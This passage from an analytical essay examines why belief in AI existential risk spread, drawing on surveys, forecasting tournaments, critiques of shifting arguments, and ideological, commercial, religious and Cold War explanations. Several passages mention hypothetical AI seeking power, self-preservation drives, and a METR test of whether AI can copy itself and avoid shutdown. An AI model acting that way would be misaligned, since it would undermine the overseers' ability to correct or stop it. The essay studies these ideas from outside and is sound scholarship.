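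The relationship is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey. They know the terms because of their work, and many probably chose the work because they were already worried. That alone would produce some correlation, even if learning the terms had never changed anyone's mind.

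A sceptic could also reverse Field's explanation. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about some standard topics in machine learning, so perhaps they worry because they know less about how AI works. The survey supports this explanation no better than Field's.

People can also hold the idea without knowing its name. Although most of Field's participants did not know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Few American voters can have read Omohundro or Bostrom, but 70% of the 1,001 polled in July 2023 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

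Field included a small experiment, which can separate cause from effect. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Worry rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and a few minutes' reading gives people little knowledge of a subject. The result is evidence against the idea that a single good explanation would convert most sceptics, but it does not show what months of study would do.

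### The charge that the arguments changed

Around 2019, three people close to the community warned that belief in AI risk might be surviving the loss of its original reasons, and a belief like that may rest on loyalty or habit.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, examined Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case and thought it depended on AI going suddenly from modest to overwhelming ability, and on engineers creating the ability first and the goals afterwards. If both develop gradually and together, engineers have many chances to notice bad behaviour and correct it. He also objected to the step from "most possible goals would be dangerous" to "the machine will probably have a dangerous goal". Most ways of assembling an aeroplane's parts would produce something that cannot fly, but this is little evidence of what aircraft engineers will build.

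Tom Adamczewski compared Bostrom's argument with later ones. Bostrom had stressed a sudden jump that gives one project a decisive lead. Later writers described AI that gradually escapes control, people who misuse it, or rivalry that makes the world less stable. Adamczewski noted that nobody had yet examined these newer arguments as thoroughly as Bostrom had examined his own, although people still gave the problem the same priority.

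Richard Ngo, a researcher in the field, counted six arguments for working on AI safety. Several good arguments normally make a conclusion more likely, but Ngo thought that people in a field should suspect themselves of motivated reasoning when their reasons change and their conclusion stays the same.

Bernardi gave a later example in *Big Picture AI Safety*. Early writers imagined a machine that reasons its way to general intelligence and seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Bernardi offered a new explanation for the same predicted danger, arguing that if such a model seeks power, it may have learned to do so from people, and instrumental convergence may have nothing to do with it.

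Believers can reply that a danger may have several independent causes. Suppose there are six arguments, each with a 10% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

The answer changes if all six arguments share a premise, such as that people will fail to correct a dangerous machine in time. Suppose this premise has a 20% chance of being true and, if it is true, each argument's remaining steps have an independent 50% chance of holding. Each argument still has a 10% chance of being sound, but the chance that at least one is sound falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or just under 20%. Arguments that share a premise are like judges who copied the same person. Anyone who appeals to several arguments therefore needs to say which premises those arguments share.

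The conclusion also changed somewhat. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as fast as possible in 1996 and an international ban in 2025. Research plans changed too. Evan Hubinger, one of the 17 experts, defended MIRI's early theoretical work on the grounds that researchers had no capable models to experiment on then, and said that the best work is now empirical. People committed to a fixed conclusion would have had little reason to change their plans.

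The belief that superintelligence matters more than almost anything else has lasted. Yudkowsky held it when he expected a benevolent machine and kept it when he came to expect a deadly one. This could be reasonable, since a sufficiently powerful technology matters whether it turns out well or badly. But it could also mean that he never questioned the subject's importance.

A fairer test of motivated reasoning is whether people become less confident in a conclusion when an argument for it fails. Someone who was worried because they expected a sudden takeoff, and who now expects a gradual one, should become less worried, at least until they have examined a new argument that justifies their earlier level of worry. Surveys have rarely followed the same people closely enough to show whether this happens.

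### Bringing believers and sceptics together

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people spent several months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. The AI experts and the superforecasters barely moved towards each other's views. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

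The institute then brought together a smaller group of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. For eight weeks in 2023 they read background material, questioned experts and looked for events that would change their minds. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

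To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Seven of the independent judges in the earlier example, all saying yes, would be enough. The sceptics met 11 worried people and hardly changed their estimates, so they must have thought these people were much less than 70% reliable, or that they had taken their views from the same few sources.

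Disagreements about existential risk from AI seem to come more from beliefs about causes and the future than from values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into separate premises. It paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for the points where the reasoning first diverged. About two-thirds of these points concerned causes and forecasts, 19% concerned current facts and 11% concerned values. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

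Podcast guests are not typical experts, and for 76% of the conclusions the language models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. Still, Koçak and colleagues reached much the same result as the eight-week study, in which people could question each other directly.

Disagreements about causes and forecasts should shrink as evidence arrives, and some evidence has arrived. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated progress, especially the more sceptical superforecasters. But when the institute checked the forecasts that had come due, the people who worried more about extinction had not been noticeably more accurate overall. Short-term accuracy therefore does little to help outsiders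 decide whom to trust about the long term.

### Proposed norms for research

Insiders have complained about the field's standards of evidence for years. Nine of the 17 experts objected to overly theoretical arguments, mainly those in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book. Turner criticised people for using loose analogies to reason about subjects they do not know well, and for not looking for ways to test their theories. Ajeya Cotra thought some groups, including MIRI, had been too secretive about their results.

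*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found a similar weakness in a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample was small and one person classified the papers, but the margin of error suggests that fewer than about 28% of such papers have this kind of check.

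The paper proposes eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish failed results, keep a running list of what they do not know, and have at least one hostile team try to overturn any major safety claim. Anyone who withheld material would have to list what was missing, justify the decision and explain how reviewers could get access. If Anthropic had followed this last rule for its redactions, the evidence would still not have been public, but readers would have known what kind of evidence they were taking on trust.

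Following the principles would take time and money, and a laboratory that adopted them alone would publish more slowly than its rivals. The paper therefore proposes that conferences, funders and groups of laboratories adopt them together. Funders have the most leverage because much of the field depends on a few of them, but they would have to pay for replications that may embarrass their own grantees.

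These rules suit experiments better than arguments about the distant future, because nobody can replicate an intelligence explosion. For such arguments, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend structured disagreement, including workshops where opponents debate and exercises where safety and ethics researchers test a system together. The Forecasting Research Institute's experience suggests that such meetings will seldom produce agreement. Unlike a poll of colleagues, though, they can show where in an argument two people disagree.

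Ordinary criticism sometimes gets errors corrected without a formal code. In November 2025 the institute reported results from a new panel of AI experts, including a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress best described events. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the EA Forum, objected that this was not the probability of rapid progress. Within days the institute corrected the wording in its report.

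## Rival explanations of why the ideas spread

Deference can explain how an idea passes from leaders to followers, but not why leaders, donors and companies took up this one. Critics, historians and believers give different reasons: a transhumanist ideology, commercial interest, religious habits of thought, the Cold War, and progress in AI itself.

Why people came to believe that superintelligence is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence either way about whether the room is at 20 degrees. Origins do matter when people treat a belief's popularity as evidence. If a company is 90% likely to call its product dangerously powerful whether or not it is, the announcement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. By contrast, readers can check the steps of Good's argument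 without knowing why he made it.

### Ideology: transhumanism and eugenics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope of settling space and eventually re-engineering the universe. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 discussion, Torres says that they invented the acronym to avoid listing all of the movements someone like Bostrom belonged to whenever they mentioned him in a draft.

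They published the full argument in 2024, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, summarises it. Much of the drive to build AGI, they argue, rests on values from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Its racism and other prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI, who use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. In the Truthdig discussion, they traced the line of descent:

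1. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. Some of them imagined going further and creating a superior species, and this became transhumanism.
3. From the 1970s, genetic engineering and then the prospect of nanotechnology and AI suggested faster ways to do it.
4. Modern transhumanists shaped the other movements, whose members and donors now help to fund and build AGI.

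If this explanation is right, the same people should appear repeatedly, and they do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both went from the Extropians to institutes that influenced the founders of AI companies. The link to eugenics is also real. Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), begin their history of transhumanism with two British scientists of the 1920s, J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal, who both recommended eugenics alongside genetic engineering. But both men were also socialists, and Haldane criticised mainstream eugenicists for using outdated biology to make class and racial inequality look natural. The views of an idea's early supporters are a poor guide to those of its present supporters. Bernal's Marxism, for example, is not evidence that OpenAI is Marxist.

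The evidence of lasting prejudice includes a message Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996, during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. He published it himself in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quotes his statement that black people are "more stupid" than white people, and his next sentence, "I like that sentence and think it is true." He added that most people would hear this as hatred, and used a racial slur to express what they would hear.

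In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the 1996 message disgusting and wrote that it had not accurately represented his views even then. He had apologised on the mailing list within 24 hours. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening, including some uses that count as enhancement. He left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. *Linkpost: Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, a post on the EA Forum, said this read as though he might still partly hold his old view. Oxford accepted the apology as sincere.

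The dispute is partly over the word "eugenics". Torres counts free parental choice as "liberal eugenics", while Bostrom reserves the term mainly for something worse. The message is strong evidence of what a leading member of the list was willing to write in 1996, but it does little to explain why the argument for superintelligence spread. It was not about AI, and few converts can have read it before 2023.

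Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked for signs of the same neglect in 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none made it central. But the language models that sorted the papers had to assign each to a single category, and the definition of AI ethics included research on discrimination. A paper mainly about racial harm would therefore usually have counted as ethics, which partly explains why no safety paper made race central.

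In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, Brennan objects that the label groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay kills people whom AI could have saved. Brennan grants that they share assumptions, including that human minds are not unique and that intelligent life should spread to the stars, but compares this to Republicans and Democrats both believing in elections and free speech. Brennan also complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

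Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone associated with the movements believes everything in the bundle, according to Globaia's digest of their paper. Torres also argues that "doomers" and accelerationists imagine much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. But that difference leads doomers to demand an international ban and accelerationists to campaign against regulation, so the label they share is little help in predicting what someone will do.

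James Hughes and Eli Sennesh defend a left-wing futurism on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They compare the TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory and argue that it ignores each movement's progressive wing. The examples of Haldane and Bernal support the second point, but the comparison to a conspiracy theory is unfair because the overlaps between these movements are public and easy to document.

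Ideology also does not easily explain when the ideas spread. In the 2023 discussion, Gebru recalled hearing more than ten years earlier about a speech in which Thiel told effective altruists to work on AI. People who thought that way were then on the fringe, and many AI researchers laughed at Musk's warnings. The ideology has changed little since, but by Gebru's own account its supporters have acquired money and a leading role in the industry.

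### Interest: companies and donors

In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan attributes the idea's spread mainly to money. He writes that "a well-resourced movement has given it money and access to power". He argues that company leaders who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, and that a company claiming to build humanity's last invention can justify an enormous valuation without steady profits. In his account, debate about a distant disaster also draws public attention away from warehouse workers whom software monitors and fires.

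*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays that present AGI as the next age of human history, which obscures the role of choices by particular firms and investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) points out that both fear and hope can turn building AGI into a moral duty. For example, OpenAI promises to navigate "massive risks", while Andreessen calls preventable deaths from delaying AI "a form of murder".

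The warnings began decades before there was anything to sell, which counts against the explanation that commercial interest produced them. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines operated at a higher level, the catastrophe of their dominance would come "nearer and nearer". Turing had said something similar in 1951. For most of the next sixty years, the subject was more likely to damage a reputation than to make anyone rich, as both Yudkowsky and Bostrom recalled.

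Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, suggests in a working paper that effective altruists created the fear of superintelligence as a strategy. On this account, they turned transhumanist optimism into a message about safety to shape policy and research, while still promoting the same technologies. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom were afraid of superintelligence before the effective altruism movement existed. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger around 2002, and Bostrom published his first paper on existential risk that year. Strategy may still explain how later organisations presented the danger.

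Commercial interest explains much of what happened after companies had products. Lazar and Nelson observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. O'Sullivan's best example is the OpenAI board's removal of Altman in November 2023, which Microsoft and the employees helped to reverse. The reversal is good evidence that commercial pressure can override a company's stated principles, but not that nobody believed in them, because the directors acted on theirs and lost their seats.

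The people O'Sullivan accuses do not all have the same interests. Yudkowsky wants a ban that would end the companies' main project. Founders such as Suleyman reply that they are trying to reduce the harms while keeping the benefits. Altman's private emails also count against the idea that inevitability is only a sales pitch, since he told Musk much the same thing months before OpenAI opened. But the opinion was convenient for a man who wanted to start a laboratory, so he may have been slow to question it even if he was sincere.

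### Religion: prophecy and salvation

Belief in a coming superintelligence resembles eschatology, religious teaching about the end of the world. Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, reads the singularity as a modern myth that updates old ideas of salvation. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, mocks excitement about AGI with the heading "The AGI Coming is Nigh!"

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan finds more exact parallels between Christian thought and debates about AI. Late medieval theologians distinguished between what God actually does, which respects a moral and natural order, and everything an all-powerful God could do. AI researchers similarly distinguish between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. Christians also disagreed about whether to hasten the perfection of mind or to fear it. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin welcomed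 a planetary intelligence that would push the old humanity aside, as some accelerationists do today.

German philosophers argued over what parallels of this kind prove. In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the modern belief in progress was Christian eschatology in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had formed the idea of progress from their own accumulating discoveries, then overused it to answer questions about the purpose of history that Christianity had taught them to ask. If Blumenberg was right, an idea can be sound even when people stretch it to answer questions inherited from religion.

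A religious explanation predicts that believers will create rituals and keep their faith when prophecies fail. The Berkeley winter festival fits the first prediction, and Good's repeatedly postponed dates could fit the second. Yudkowsky fits less well, because he stopped expecting salvation and began to expect extinction. Moynihan adds that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction leaves nobody in it who cares about right and wrong.

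Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, infers from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This inference commits the genetic fallacy, since an engineer who reports a crack in a dam may be right even though stories about great floods are ancient. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, traces the attack on AI "millenarianism" to theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century, so if religious origins refuted an opinion, they would refute this criticism too.

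The resemblance still helps identify where people may be exaggerating. Someone who grew up with stories of a last judgement may find it natural to think that a single event will settle everything for ever, or that a friendly superintelligence would end all disagreement. Neither idea follows from Good's feedback loop, which might run slowly, stop early or happen in many places at once.

### Cold War thinking

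O'Sullivan begins his history at RAND, where strategists planned for nuclear war in the 1950s. He argues that RAND encouraged people to see intelligence as pure calculation, separate from culture and politics, and that the pioneers of AI inherited this view. Some of them had direct ties to RAND, including Allen Newell, who worked there when he and Herbert Simon developed their first reasoning programs.

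O'Sullivan's own examples are less convincing. He cites the test for machine intelligence that Turing published in 1950, but Turing worked in England and had been thinking about intelligent machines since the 1940s. He also writes that Ulam recalled von Neumann describing machines that improve their own design, but Ulam's account mentions only accelerating technology.

The Cold War's influence is easier to recognise in later writing about races, such as the contest between two countries that Vinge feared most in 1998, than in the idea of existential risk. An article on IEET recommends the nuclear scenarios of RAND's Herman Kahn as a better starting point than Bostrom's paperclips because in Kahn's scenarios a large part of humanity dies and the rest survives. Bostrom's insistence on the difference between most people dying and everybody dying must have come from somewhere else.

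Bell and Taillandier's longer history treats the Cold War as a turning point for transhumanism rather than its origin. In the mid-twentieth century, the movement's main centre shifted from Britain to the United States, and computing and AI joined biology among the technologies expected to remake humanity. Its politics moved from socialism towards liberalism. By the 1990s the liberals had split between Extropians such as More, who rejected state power, and others such as Bostrom, who wanted governments and markets to control dangerous technology together. Hopes for a posthuman future had therefore crossed from Britain to America decades before Bostrom had an institute at Oxford.

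Even within America, transhumanists disagreed about how the posthuman future would arrive. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021), which borrows the title of Yudkowsky's 1996 web page, identifies three pictures of that future, each with its own view of who or what makes history. Taillandier's later conference paper, *Technologies of the planetary future*, argues that AI safety experts also promote a vision of world politics when they call on scientists, governments and companies to guide humanity towards AGI together. That helps explain why officials used to strategic planning found the subject familiar, but not why teenagers on a mailing list took it up.

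### Evidence: did AI progress bear the ideas out?

Believers often give a simpler explanation, that people accepted the arguments because AI improved. If so, opinions should have changed when AI did, and the early forecasts should look accurate in hindsight, but their record is mixed.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not by 2000 | Wrong |
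| Good, 1965: the first one will be a large neural network that learns from reward and punishment | Partly borne out: leading systems are neural networks, which learn mostly from text and partly from reward |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Bostrom, 1998: computers reach his higher estimate of the brain's speed between 2015 and 2024 | Right: Japan's Fugaku did so in 2020 |
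| Bostrom, 1998: neuroscientists know enough to copy the brain's principles by about 2012 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, around 2000: programmers write an AI that understands and improves its own code | Wrong about the route that developers took |
| Poggio, October 2014: no computer will describe a picture for at least twenty years | Wrong within a month |
| Superforecasters, 2022: a 2.3% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It happened in July 2025 |

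Enthusiasts often predicted advances in AI too early, and sceptics often predicted them too late. O'Sullivan claims that human-level AI always remains "a couple of decades" away, near enough to attract investment but too far away for anyone to be held to account. That describes Good, who guessed 1978 and then the end of the century, but it fits recent surveys badly. In 2016, the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. The estimate fell to 38 years in the 2022 survey and 24 in the 2023 survey. If the predicted date were simply moving back as time passed, the number of years would have stayed the same.

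Yudkowsky's mistake about how AI would be built matters more than anyone's mistake about dates, because much of the early theory, including Bostrom's advice to give a superintelligence an explicit top goal, depended on the assumption that people would design the agent by hand. Developers cannot find a trained network's goals by reading its code, and the network has no short program that it could rewrite to improve itself. Companies therefore now measure a different feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research.

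In 2004, Yudkowsky worried that programmers would copy only a small part of human motivation. That worry is less pressing now that language models learn a great deal about what people value from human writing. But a model that understands values may still not act on them. Because its behavior comes from training, developers also cannot write its goals directly, so they have lost one way of controlling it.

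Progress in AI cannot explain why the argument about superintelligence first spread. By 2010 the argument had already led people to found two institutes, an annual conference and DeepMind. Neural networks did not make their breakthrough in recognising photographs until 2012.

The timing fits much better after that breakthrough. Silva found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers accepted at the ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Donations to the field also grew in those years, so the increase does not show which cause had the larger effect. The cases of Hinton and Bengio help more in separating the two causes, because both men already knew the argument and changed their minds only after seeing what language models could do.

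They saw evidence that AI was becoming very capable, and sooner than most experts had expected. This was much weaker evidence that improvement would become explosive, or that a superintelligence would kill everybody. A person who was right about the first claim may deserve to be heard on the other two, but still has to argue for them separately.

### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these accounts are compatible, because they concern different people at different times. Transhumanism explains who was willing to think about superintelligence in the 1990s, when the state of AI gave little reason to. Donors' money explains how some of those people could make it their career. AI progress is the best explanation for the researchers who joined them later. A company can also use a sincere warning as an advertisement. Religion and the Cold War explain the form the idea took more than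 how many people accepted it.

The explanations conflict when someone claims that one cause was enough. O'Sullivan denies that the idea is spreading because experts broadly agree that superintelligence is the most urgent problem. He is right that they do not agree on that, but in surveys many researchers outside the movement take the danger seriously, and their opinion has influenced governments. Crediting AI progress alone leaves out the organisations that had existed for years and were ready to explain that progress to the public.

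Gebru and Torres also disagree with O'Sullivan about why companies want to build AGI. They emphasise ideology, whereas he writes that "profit" is "really what all this is about". The answer seems to differ by company. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI before anyone could sell it, while Microsoft and Amazon invested once they could see a market. Large companies had ordinary commercial reasons to pursue deep learning, so powerful AI would probably have arrived even if the Extropians had never existed. It is less likely that, without them, the companies building it would have described their goal as superintelligence.
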